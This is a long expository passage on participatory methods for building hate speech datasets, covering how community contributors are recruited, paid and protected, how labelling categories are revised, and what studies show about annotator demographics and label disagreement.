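Before a community can make any decisions, someone has to choose who will speak for it. Caselli and colleagues define a community as people with dense social relations and at least one thing in common, such as a place, an interest or a position in society. The people affected by a classifier rarely have a membership list, so most teams approach them through an organisation or a profession.

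For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) recruited 13 fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to build XtremeSpeech, a dataset of 20,297 passages from social media and messaging apps. The fact-checkers entered hostile posts they came across in their own networks, so the project did not depend on the kind of keyword search that would pick up the greeting in the earlier example. They also helped design the labels.

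It is doubtful whether the fact-checkers are members of the affected communities that the team says it is empowering. The team's anthropologists chose them for their independence, local knowledge and familiarity with extreme speech. The team calls them a "gateway" because their job brings them into contact both with the groups that spread such speech and with the groups it targets, which makes them well-informed intermediaries. Religious minorities account for 65% of the target labels in the Indian data and immigrants for 44% in the German data, yet the paper's data statement gives only the annotators' gender, profession and native language. Both Kenyan annotators were men, although 396 of the Kenyan passages targeted women.

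Intermediaries such as fact-checkers are worth using because they have experience weighing evidence and already see this material in their jobs. A project that relies on them should say that it consulted informed professionals, and should check their decisions with members of the targeted groups.

Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that builds datasets and tools against online abuse and misinformation, has recruited people closer to the abuse. The fullest account of its work is *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, an ethnography that Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor published in June 2026. Chandhiramowuli followed Tattle from April to December 2024 and held 12 interviews with its staff and contributors. It discusses Tattle's difficulties frankly, but it is not an outside audit, because Chandhiramowuli helped Tattle work out its principles on pay and governance, and Tattle commented on a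 draft.

The ethnography covers two projects. One is a lexicon of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, which developers can use to filter abuse. The other is a benchmark of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely when users ask for something hateful or connected with sexual crime. Deciding what belongs in either collection requires the same kind of judgement as labelling a post "toxic". Tattle calls the people who made these judgements contributors, because they supplied words and prompts as well as labels.

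For the benchmark, Tattle invited people who belonged to, worked with or campaigned for marginalised groups, and people who had studied or worked with perpetrators. The ethnographers counted 23 participants, while *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), Tattle's final report to its funder, gives 24. They included social workers, journalists and psychologists. Most had worked with Tattle before, and existing contributors recommended some of the others. Recruiting this way finds people who trust the organisers and are likely to stay, but it tends to draw on the same network, which is the problem Táíwò raised about who gets to take part.

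Researchers who approach an organisation also have to decide whom to meet there. Wilson and colleagues also describe Equally Safe Online, a British project on gender-based abuse that they run with charities and other non-governmental organisations. At first the researchers dealt only with the heads of these organisations, but more junior staff joined later.

Combining small meetings with a larger survey can help researchers reach beyond a few spokespeople. In *First Ask Then Act (FATA)*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues propose holding focus groups with the targeted community before collecting any data, then using a questionnaire to see how widely others share the views expressed. The answers would guide how researchers search for posts, define categories and choose annotators. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may unintentionally pick an unrepresentative focus group, and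 that closed questions can oversimplify people's views. They plan to carry out a full trial on reclaimed slurs but have not yet published one.

### Agreeing the purpose

Researchers have often already won a grant for a project by the time a community group hears about it, so the group can discuss details but not whether the project is a good idea. Mona Sloane and others (2020) call the worst cases "participation-washing". Caselli and colleagues explain this as using participatory methods when participants have no significant influence on the outcome. Delgado's team concluded that computer scientists must do more than "add diversity and stir", and Abeba Birhane and others (2022) criticise projects that treat people only as sources of data, labels or evaluations.

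Wilson and colleagues admit that the charge partly fits Equally Safe Online. They developed the proposal with three organisations, but the funding process and timetable forced them to settle much of the topic and scope before, in their words, "real stakeholder engagement could occur". The partners were short of resources and often had to postpone sessions, and some sessions felt more like consultation than collaboration. After two years, the project had no finished dataset. But the participants determined what went into its new categories of abuse, whereas an earlier project in the same field had taken its categories from previous NLP research. The researchers warn that this assessment of their own work may be biased.

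Tattle's earlier project, Uli, consulted people sooner. Uli is a browser tool that hides abusive posts from the person who installs it. Between July and October 2021, before deciding what its dataset should contain, the team held interviews and focus groups with more than thirty South Asian activists and researchers. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that the participants did not mind if the tool hid too much, and that they wanted it to catch abuse that the platforms' own rules allow. The team therefore used a broader definition of gendered abuse than other datasets might.

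This answer suits Uli's purpose but would be a poor guide for a platform. When a browser tool wrongly hides a post, the author loses only one reader, who chose to use the tool. The harm of removing a harmless post, *w* in the earlier notation, is therefore small, so it makes sense to hide posts even when the probability of abuse is low. A platform that deleted posts at the same threshold would silence people who had never agreed to the risk. Such a platform should not use labels made for Uli without a new discussion of their purpose.

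Contributors to the Hindi benchmark had a narrower choice. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops tests for AI systems, funded the project and had defined a list of hazards. Tattle's task was to write 2,000 prompts covering two of them. Tattle itself chose hate, because of its previous experience. The contributors then voted on the other hazard from a list of five, and most of those who voted chose sex-related crimes. The contributors therefore helped choose the project's subject matter, but they did not vote on whether India needed a benchmark.

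Early decisions of this kind do not make participation a sham. It becomes one when the organisers present a settled matter as open. A reader can look for the following signs that participation was genuine:

- The organisers state what they had fixed before the first meeting, and who fixed it.
- They can point to a change that participants asked for, preferably one that cost time or money.
- They describe requests that they turned down, and explain why.
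- The participants include people who face the abuse, and not only the directors of partner organisations.
- Participants can refuse to go on, and the organisers do not have sole control of the finished data.

Equally Safe Online does well on the first of these because it discloses how much the researchers had decided in advance. A long list of partner logos does not show what the partners were able to change.

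### Drafting, piloting and revising the categories

A team usually needs a rough draft to start the discussion, but a draft from one place may seem natural to the people who wrote it and odd to everyone else. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, encountered this problem when they worked with journalists and activists on news about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. They wanted a dataset that marked good reporting practices and bad ones, such as blaming the victim, and that might later support tools for journalists. The project involved 79 people from 35 countries.

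The researchers wrote the first categories in English from existing guidelines and translated them into Spanish and Portuguese. In December 2024 they presented the categories to 50 participants at an online workshop. The workshop also served as a pilot, in which small groups each labelled one to three articles and discussed the results.

In the pilot, "passionate outburst", an English example of sensational language, was translated into Spanish as *crimen pasional*, a phrase that people have historically used to excuse feminicide. Participants disagreed on whether an article should give the exact location of the crime, because countries document crimes differently. They also proposed additions, including a category for passive verbs that excuse the perpetrator, which are common in Spanish-language coverage. The researchers added this category, and extended the task to photographs after the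 groups discussed how images frame a story.

Gao and colleagues then stopped seeking agreement on one set of categories for the whole world and aimed instead for a "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement good enough to build a particular tool for a particular context. They held a Spanish workshop for 31 people in May 2025 and an English one for 14 people in July. Under a tactical consensus, participants can accept a category for the tool's purpose without agreeing about every case or every reason for it.

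This worked better in Spanish than in English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America, and the organisers could group them by country or region. The Mexican group used its shared knowledge of the stigma attached to sex workers to negotiate categories for the way news stories humanise perpetrators. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. One participant from Egypt explained that English-language reports there, often written for Western readers, tend to be more progressive than Arabic ones. The English speakers learned a good deal from one another, but without a common context they found it hard to turn this into shared categories.

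Narrowing the context doubled the organising work. The Portuguese speakers from the first meeting had no equivalent workshop in Portuguese, because the researchers were still considering whether they could manage one. Participants shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier. A project on religious hatred that included members of several of the religions involved might never reach a tactical consensus. In that case it would do better to record the disagreement, as Gao and colleagues also recommend.

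XtremeSpeech used the same three main labels in all four countries. "Derogatory" passages need moderation but usually not removal, "exclusionary" ones call for or imply the exclusion of a vulnerable group, and "dangerous" ones have a reasonable chance of triggering harm. These definitions build on earlier academic work, and the fact-checkers' clearest traceable influence was on a separate set of labels for the people targeted. Two annotators in Kenya disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, ethnic groups then in power, were minorities. One said they were because political disputes set them against everybody else, while the other pointed to their numbers and their hold on powerful positions. They agreed on a new label, "large ethnic groups", and the team had every passage that might be affected relabelled. The new label now accounts for 45% of the targets in the Kenyan data, so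 an outsider's list would have misdescribed nearly half of them.

Agreement on the three main labels was lower. When a second fact-checker labelled a passage without seeing the first one's answer, alpha was 0.24 overall, 0.35 in Germany and only 0.04 in India. For "dangerous" passages, the two agreed just 19% of the time. Maronikolakis and colleagues reasonably argue that the task was unusually hard because the dataset contains no neutral posts. Another possible cause is their definition of "dangerous", which requires the speaker to have great influence over an audience with fears to exploit. The person who found the post in a local WhatsApp group could have known who was speaking, but the second fact-checker saw only the text. A pilot in which annotators compared their reasons would probably have revealed this problem.

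Tattle's pilot for Uli revealed a similar gap. Four researchers from the team, all of marginalised genders, labelled small batches for three months and simplified the categories as they went. Once their agreement score passed 0.3, they brought in outside activists and researchers. Each pair of annotators labelled a hundred posts and discussed their disagreements, then repeated this once or twice. Some annotators had misunderstood the guidelines, and others had imagined different recipients for the same post, much as the annotators in Chance and colleagues' study gave different answers for different imagined authors.

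The team responded by splitting its main question in two. Annotators now said whether a post would be gendered abuse if it was directed at a person of marginalised gender, and whether it would be gendered abuse if it was not. A third question covered explicit or aggressive language. The new questions let annotators agree about each situation separately, whereas further training might have pushed them towards one imagined recipient.

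The contributors to the slur lexicon also changed its categories. In April 2024, eight to ten people from four feminist media organisations met online for an hour each week and added words and notes to a shared spreadsheet. They pointed out that some gendered slurs also demean sex work, and suggested adding "profession" to the existing categories, which included gender, caste, religion and sexual identity. Without this addition, the lexicon would have recorded that these words insult women, but not that they do so by treating sex workers with contempt.

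Contributors to the Hindi benchmark questioned the scope of "sex-related crimes" and argued for a focus on sexual violence. The difference matters because the law determines what counts as a crime. Marital rape is not an offence in India, and Indian law defines rape as something a man does to a woman. MLCommons' definition of the hazard also included prostitution. Tattle told contributors to include any act they believed was or should be a crime in India, and added marital rape, acid attacks and caste "honour" killings to the scope.

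It is hard to say how much of this the contributors achieved. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues present the new focus as an example of the contributors' influence, while Tattle says it suggested the wider scope to the group. The final report also kept the name "sex-related crimes". Facilitators noted disagreements about whether an act should count as a crime but did not let the groups pursue them. This was sensible in a 90-minute session with prompts to write, but it left out the conflict that Caselli and colleagues regard as part of the method.

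Tattle reports that contributors wrote 359 of the 1,001 hate prompts in full. Staff wrote another 223 from stereotypes contributors had described, and produced the other 419 by filling in templates contributors had supplied. Staff therefore finalised the wording of almost two thirds of the prompts, which reduced contributors' control but allowed people to take part by talking. Some contributors were uncomfortable with shared online documents, and some joined by phone and sent their prompts over WhatsApp.

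Confident or senior people can dominate a discussion. For the careers chatbot, Wilson and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which participants answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and respond to one another's views between rounds. Only three of the original 23 participants dropped out. A labelling project could draft its definitions the same way, especially if its participants include both the director and junior staff of one charity.

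### Labelling without harming the annotators

People who have experienced abuse may find it especially painful to read more of it. Tattle opened the benchmark's documents only during the workshops, so that nobody could read them alone at night, and arranged counselling for contributors who wanted it. It held six workshops of up to 90 minutes each. The ethnographers describe a limit of one session a week, but Tattle's report shows that the last three, which dealt with sexual crimes, took place within twelve days. The deadline evidently weakened this protection as the material became more distressing.

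Letting people choose how much to take part also protects them. Uli's annotators could skip any question, and 16 of the original 20 stayed to the end. After the feminicide project's workshops, 28 people went on to label between one and 60 articles each in their own time. A group chat and a weekly video call gave them company in work they would otherwise have done alone. Gao and colleagues conclude that more participation is not always better, and that people should be able to choose how deeply to get involved.

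Tattle paid the benchmark's contributors 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. They received 1,800 rupees per workshop, plus an extra 932 rupees per workshop from money left over at the end, which raised the rate to about 1,820 rupees an hour. Tattle paid by time because it wanted open discussion rather than as many prompts as possible. For Uli, it had paid per post so that annotators could work at their own speed.

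Everyone on the benchmark received the same rate, but they viewed it differently. An assistant professor who had contributed to Tattle's work compared the payment to "a gift or a prize" and recognised that others might depend on it. Most contributors whom Chandhiramowuli interviewed were satisfied, but a writer and policy consultant who had worked on an earlier project declined to join this one because the pay was too low. Interviews with people who accepted an offer overstate how good it seemed to all those who received it.

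Gao and colleagues did not pay participants for their first workshop. They paid $60 for the later ones, including a preparatory meeting, and $100 to participants who led a group. Those who labelled articles afterwards received $40, plus $50 to $150 if they completed at least five. The researchers considered asking participants to help set these amounts, but decided that university budgets and payment rules left too little to discuss. Maronikolakis and colleagues paid fact-checkers €1.50 for each passage they found and labelled, or about €30,000 for the whole dataset.

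Conditions in ordinary data work are usually much worse. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for such time. Respondents to a union's survey may be unhappier than other workers, but a 2025 review by the research project Fairwork, cited by Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, also found low pay, with only four of 16 online work platforms paying at least the local minimum wage.

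*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports from Nairobi that data labellers often earn just a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame before starting a second job as the human behind sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements.

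Tattle's workshops compare well with this, but they did not provide a living. A contributor who attended all six earned about 16,400 rupees (about $180) for nine hours' work. Most data workers need steady employment, which a short, well-paid project for people with other jobs does not provide.

MLCommons funded the benchmark as a pilot, and Tattle learned that it was unlikely to get money for a larger dataset built in the same way, because funders would find it too expensive. If all 23 contributors had attended every workshop, their fees would have come to only about 377,000 rupees, or $4,200. But Tattle was competing with companies that pay a tenth of its hourly rate, and its method also needs staff to recruit people, lead discussions and review every prompt.

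### Deciding on the licence and upkeep

A finished dataset still needs someone to decide who may use it and to keep it up to date. Updates are especially important for a list of slurs, because abusers keep inventing new ones. Tattle has maintained and expanded its lexicon since the project that produced it ended, and has explored offering it to social media companies, which rarely have staff who understand abuse in Indian languages. It had to consider whether companies that had neglected the problem should get the lexicon free, and whether contributors should receive royalties if the companies paid.

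Tattle wanted contributors to share in these decisions, but most of those interviewed did not want to. Some had more urgent problems. Tattle's research lead said that journalists who had faced physical violence did not see online abuse as their biggest concern, and that one asked why Tattle was trying to solve it at all. Most also thought dealing with platforms was outside their expertise and preferred to leave it to the people running the project. Those who had a view usually thought the platforms should have the data, even for free, if this would protect anyone. One contributor called the arrangement unfair but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option".

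One exception was a contributor who had previously worked on a Tattle dataset as a researcher, and who questioned the benchmark's licensing terms and argued for more independent control. This person already knew how datasets are shared, which suggests that some of the others' reluctance came from unfamiliarity. Tattle had invited the contributors for their knowledge of abuse and paid them to attend workshops about it, so many were unlikely to volunteer to supervise a licence.

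This reluctance comes from fewer than a dozen contributors, since the 12 interviews also included staff. It is still a reason not to assume that every community wants shared control, and Gao and colleagues likewise found that people wanted different amounts of involvement. A project could pay a few willing contributors to sit on a small committee that can refuse particular uses, and tell everyone else what the committee decides. People who don't want to attend meetings could then leave decisions to people they know, rather than to the organisers by default.

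Some language communities have written their own licences to discourage outsiders from taking data without giving anything back. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues mention the Kaitiakitanga License and the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. These communities existed before their datasets, whereas Tattle's contributors came together for a few workshops and the group changes from one project to the next, so it is less clear who would enforce such a licence for them.

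Projects can share credit with participants more easily than control. Arora and colleagues listed every Uli annotator as a co-author except one who asked to remain anonymous, and Gao and colleagues thanked their participants by name, but such credit gives people no say over a company that later uses their work. Even a committee that could refuse access to the data or attach conditions could not make a platform act on what the data reveals. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues point to Meta's Trusted Partner programme, which asks expert organisations to report harm to users at risk. Some of those partners reviewed the programme and found that it left them with much of the burden and risk, without a commitment from Meta to remedy the harm.

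Upkeep depends on money as well as willingness. Tattle's *Building a Safety Benchmark Dataset in Hindi*, a page on its website, lists the benchmark project as concluded, although Caselli and colleagues advise researchers never to stop designing. Wilson and colleagues expect academic funding to make upkeep difficult for Equally Safe Online too. A project can reduce the problem by setting aside part of its first budget for a later round of revision, including pay for contributors, and by showing users the date its categories were last checked.

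## Choosing which differences between annotators to recruit for

A team that wants a varied pool of annotators must choose which differences to recruit for, because it cannot cover them all. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyses sexism labels from 725 annotators whose gender, age, ethnicity, education and country were known. Those five traits alone gave 266 combinations, with fewer than three people in each on average. Adding politics, religion, dialect and experience of abuse would have divided the pool further.

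A good recruiting policy has to allow for two findings, which can both be true. Early studies pointed to race, age and political beliefs as the traits that change labels most, which makes them the obvious ones to recruit for. Later studies found that knowing an annotator's social group barely helps to predict that person's labels, which could suggest that recruiting by group is a waste of money.

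### Early findings on identity and belief

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether members of a group rate comments about that group differently from outsiders. A contractor recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. The 25,500 comments came from news sites, and two thirds mentioned one of the two groups. Five people from each pool rated each comment.

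Overall, the pools gave very similar ratings. The odds that a control rater would call a comment toxic were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ rater, so if LGBTQ raters called 30% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 29% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was smaller and not statistically significant. The widest gap was on threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool, but the pools disagreed strongly about threats on fewer than 1% of comments.

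Two pools of annotators can give similar ratings on average and still disagree about individual comments. On about 12% of comments, an identity pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least a full point on a four-point scale, with the identity pool sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for using in-group raters on comments about their group.

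The evidence is weaker than it looks. Two thirds of all comments mentioned one of the groups, so 71% is only slightly above the overall share. Two panels of five people from the same pool would also differ by a full point on some comments, and the study did not measure how often this happens. The raters had passed a screening test with explanations for wrong answers, which may have made the pools more alike.

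Beliefs separated annotators much more sharply. In the study described earlier, Sap and colleagues compared annotators' ratings with their scores on questionnaires about free speech, racism, traditional values and other matters. Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate five anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.51). Squaring this correlation shows that the beliefs account for about 26% of the differences between annotators' average ratings. The gap between Black and White annotators on these posts, 0.30 standard deviations, would account for only about 2% even if the two groups had been the same size.

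However, a scale of racist beliefs measures something close to the judgement it predicts, since someone who denies that racial inequality exists is unlikely to find much racism in a post. The effect of beliefs also varies with the text. People who scored higher on the same scale rated posts in AAE as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.09. For posts with swearwords, the best predictor of offensiveness ratings was attachment to traditional values, with a correlation of 0.25. No single belief would therefore work as a general criterion for recruiting annotators.

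In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) focused on demographic traits. For the offensiveness part of their dataset, POPQUORN, they recruited a sample of 262 people that matched the US population by sex, age and race. These people gave 13,036 ratings to 1,500 Reddit comments, on a scale from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"), and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.29. Pei and Jurgens used a regression to estimate how far each group's ratings differed from a reference group's ratings of the same comments.

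Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher, White annotators 0.10 points lower, and Hispanic or Latino annotators 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Non-binary people rated comments 0.24 points lower than men did, but ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between education levels. Pei and Jurgens concluded that researchers should collect labels from a demographically balanced pool.

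### Many ratings from few people

Each POPQUORN annotator rated about 50 comments. A pool of 262 annotators that mirrors the US population has about 35 Black members. If one of them is strict about everything, the regression counts that person's 50 high ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence that Black annotators are strict.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the analysis and added a personal starting point for each annotator. The table gives each estimated difference in points on the five-point scale, with its standard error in brackets. The standard error measures how far the estimate might be off by chance.

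| Comparison | Without personal starting points | With personal starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic or Latino and Asian annotators | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) |
| Non-binary people and men | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.21) |

The estimates hardly moved, but the uncertainty more than tripled, and none of the demographic differences remained statistically significant. For Black annotators, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to +0.50. POPQUORN leaves open whether race and age matter, because 262 people are too few to distinguish a real group difference from chance variation in who signed up. The analysis by Goyal and colleagues probably understates its uncertainty in the same way, because their regression didn't include a separate baseline for each rater.

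These standard errors also show roughly how much strictness varies between annotators. When each annotator gives *m* ratings, allowing for personal starting points multiplies the squared standard error by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of the remaining variation in ratings that comes from some annotators being stricter than others. In POPQUORN, the squared standard error grew about 13-fold and *m* is about 50, so *ρ* is roughly 0.24. About a quarter of the disagreement over a given comment therefore comes from lasting differences in strictness that the recorded demographic traits do not explain.

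### The ecological fallacy

If social groups shape labels, a program given an annotator's groups should predict that person's labels better. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 Americans had given to social media comments. They trained annotator models, which predict how a particular person or group would label a text.

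The basic version had a separate final layer for each annotator. A second version added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. The third had the same extra layers but assigned annotators to groups at random, so the team could tell whether any improvement came from the groups or just from a larger model.

The groups made no significant difference. On a measure that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, the three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100 for women's labels, and 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men's. Results for non-binary people varied too much to support a conclusion, because the data included only 23 of them.

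Orlikowski and colleagues explain the result with the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In the invented figures for the greeting, 80% of in-group annotators find it harmless. An engineer who predicted "not toxic" for all of them would be wrong about one in five, and could not tell which ones from the group average.

Recruiting by group may still be useful despite their result. The basic model had already learned from about 17 of each annotator's own labels, which reflect any influence of that person's background. A team recruiting new annotators has no such labels yet. The comments also covered all kinds of toxicity, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more with texts that often mention the annotators' groups.

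### Three parts of a judgement

In October 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, published an analysis that largely reconciles these findings. (This is a different team from the one that surveyed 135 hate speech datasets.) It writes each judgement as a sum:

label = baseline + group effect + individual variation

The baseline is the share of a broad pool of annotators who would call the post toxic. The group effect is how far people with the annotator's social background depart from that baseline on this post. Individual variation is the remainder, which averages zero among people with the same background.

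Suppose a pool has two equal groups, and 50% of the first group and 60% of the second would call a post toxic. If "toxic" counts as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, the baseline is 0.55 and the group effects are −0.05 and +0.05. A member of the second group who answers "toxic" has a label of 1 = 0.55 + 0.05 + 0.40, and one who answers "not toxic" has a label of 0 = 0.55 + 0.05 − 0.60. The last term in each sum is the individual part, which is at least eight times as large as the group effect.

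The variance of the answers, a measure of how much they differ, is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each group's rate lies 0.05 from the overall rate, so group membership explains 0.05² = 0.0025 of that variance, or about 1% of it. Knowing someone's group also doesn't help in guessing their answer, because guessing "toxic" for everybody would be right 55% of the time and no strategy that used the groups could do better.

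Agreement between annotators is just as poor a guide. On average, two people agree 51% of the time if they come from the same group and 50% if they come from different groups. The table shows how both measures grow as the groups differ more.

| Share of each group that says "toxic" | Gap between groups | Variance explained by group | Extra agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 1% | 1 point |
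| 45% and 65% | 20 points | 4% | 4 points |
| 40% and 70% | 30 points | 9% | 9 points |
| 20% and 70% | 50 points | 25% | 25 points |

Both measures depend on the square of the gap, so they make moderate gaps look tiny. Even with the very large gap in the last row, which comes from the greeting, individual differences account for three quarters of the variance.

Real datasets fall near the top of this table. Wang and colleagues analysed POPQUORN, D3CODE (whose annotators came from 21 countries) and DICES (in which people judged the safety of conversations with chatbots). No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same item in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Agreement within groups differed from agreement across groups by at most 3.1 percentage points, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

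These small figures can reflect large differences between groups. In the two-group example, an agreement difference of 3.1 points would require a gap of about 18 points between the groups. A trait that explains 6.2% of the variance is compatible with groups whose rates typically lie up to 12 points from the baseline. These conversions are only approximate because the real datasets have more than two groups, and the groups differ in size.

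### Why averaging reveals the group effect

Individual variation is positive for some people and negative for others, so it tends to cancel out when a team averages many answers. If one answer has individual variance *σ*², the average of *n* independent answers has variance *σ*²/*n*. The group effect does not cancel, because it shifts every member's expected answer in the same direction.

In the example, suppose a researcher compares one person from each group. The expected difference between their answers is 10 points, but the random error is typically about 70 points, so the comparison shows almost nothing. With 100 people from each group, the expected difference is still 10 points, but the typical error falls to 7, so the researcher can begin to detect the group difference.

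This explains much of the conflict between the earlier studies. Orlikowski and colleagues tried to predict single labels, where individual variation is largest. Pei and Jurgens compared averages over whole groups. Sap and colleagues also averaged each person's ratings over the five posts of a given type, which removed some of the noise before they looked for effects of race or belief.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Telling a model about the annotator's background barely improved its predictions of individual labels, but the correlation between its predictions and a post's average label rose from 0.43 to at least 0.53. That increase overstates the evidence for group effects, which partly cancel when a team averages over the whole pool. The models also improved because they predicted near-unanimous agreement less often. For averages within a single group, which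 are a better test, the correlation rose only from 0.27 to about 0.30.

A group effect that explains 1% of the variance can still determine how a moderation system labels a post. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts like the one in the example and asks one person about each. Hiring from the second group instead of the first would produce about 1,000 more "toxic" labels. A majority vote among 101 annotators would label such a post "toxic" half the time if all the annotators came from the first group, and about 98% of the time if all came from the second.

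Individual variation includes every trait the researchers did not ask about, as well as carelessness and chance. Wang and colleagues considered only demographic traits, so they counted an annotator's views on free speech or memories of online abuse as individual variation wherever these did not correlate with demographics. The strong correlations that Sap and colleagues found suggest that asking annotators a few questions about their beliefs could help explain some of this variation.

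### Texts that bring group effects out

A group's average over a dataset can hide how its members judge particular posts. In D3CODE, annotators from Japan were less likely than others to call posts offensive. Yet Wang and colleagues describe a post on a historically sensitive topic that most annotators found inoffensive and a Japanese annotator found offensive. One person's answer proves little, but a dataset-wide average would miss cases like this.

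*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) studies polarised items, where answers cluster around two or more separate points on the scale. Its measure of polarisation runs from 0, for a single cluster, to 1. In a simulated example, a misogynistic comment scores 0.62 when men and women rate it together, but 0.10 among the women and 0.37 among the men. Much of the polarisation is therefore between men and women, although the men are also somewhat divided among themselves.

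They also show why a team should examine posts one at a time. Suppose women find one comment toxic and men do not, while the reverse is true of a second comment. If the team combines the ratings of both comments, the two effects will cancel and men and women will look equally divided. The same could have happened in the study by Goyal and colleagues, where the annotator pools disagreed in both directions but had nearly identical averages.

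Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found a statistically significant link between polarisation and annotators' race in three of four real datasets, and between polarisation and gender or being transgender in three. Most links were weak, and the strongest, for transgender annotators, was based on only 31 annotations. The paper's explanation of positive and negative scores also conflicts with its formula, so the results are better evidence that these traits matter than of how they matter.

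In the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some polarisation remained however the researchers divided the annotators. They call this "inherent polarization" and suspect that the relevant group was missing from such small panels. In the two datasets with about 70 or more annotators per item, they could always find a grouping that removed the polarisation. But any three people who gave the same answer would count as a group, so the finding is better evidence of the limits of small panels than of the causes of disagreement.

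Maurer and colleagues looked for combinations of annotator and text characteristics that affected ratings in four datasets, with more than 25,000 texts and 8,000 annotators in total. Their statistical method shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero, leaving only the clearer ones. In POPQUORN and in Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of social media comments, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, but several combinations did. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. A team that recruited for age and ignored politics could easily miss this pattern.

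Researchers split the D3CODE annotators at random into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. About 40% of the effects that survived the analysis were combinations of an annotator trait with particular kinds of words. For instance, women appeared to give higher ratings to texts containing slurs related to prostitution. The only trait that survived by itself in both halves was a moral belief, the importance people attach to protecting the vulnerable. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, so a pattern in one pool of annotators may be absent from another with the same demographic make-up.

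In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors, ahead of every demographic trait, were whether annotators were fine with seeing a particular comment and whether they thought it should be removed. A team cannot recruit by these answers because they are further judgements about the comment, which annotators can make only after reading it. The accompanying questions, such as whether a person has been a target of toxic comments, are more useful for recruiting because people can answer them in advance.

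Ambiguous texts are the most promising place to look for group effects. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) found that demographic information improved predictions mainly on texts where annotators disagreed or a text-only model's predictions were uncertain. Many other posts are clear to nearly everyone. In the sexism data, Mohammadi and colleagues attributed about 8% of the variation in labels to annotators' demographic traits and most of the rest to the tweets. That 8% covers several traits at once and includes differences between tweets, so it is not directly comparable with the percentages Wang and colleagues report for single traits.

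### A recruiting rule

A team should look at the posts to decide which traits to recruit for. It can read a sample, note which groups the posts target and whose dialect or slang they contain, and look for annotators from those groups first. For the greeting, this means Black annotators, including people who use the reclaimed word with friends and people who dislike it. For texts with slurs aimed at women, Maurer and colleagues recommend many women from different backgrounds. A pilot with a mixed pool of annotators can show which posts people read differently, so that the team does not assign scarce in-group annotators to posts that everyone reads alike.

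Matching annotators to posts can also create false patterns. In Measuring Hate Speech, Hindu annotators more often received texts full of slang and misspellings, which they tended to rate as not hateful. Maurer and colleagues treat the resulting effect as an accident of sampling. If only women label posts about women, nobody can tell whether high ratings come from the posts or from the annotators. The team should therefore give out-group annotators some of the same posts and give everyone some unrelated posts.

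Demographic questions are not enough, so the team should also ask whether people have been targets of online abuse, whether they use the dialect in question, and how much harm they think hate speech does. This need not take long, as Sap and colleagues used only one question for each belief in their second study. They also assigned each post to two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators, which guaranteed some variety in both race and politics. A new project should try to vary politics among the Black annotators too, which their design did not do.

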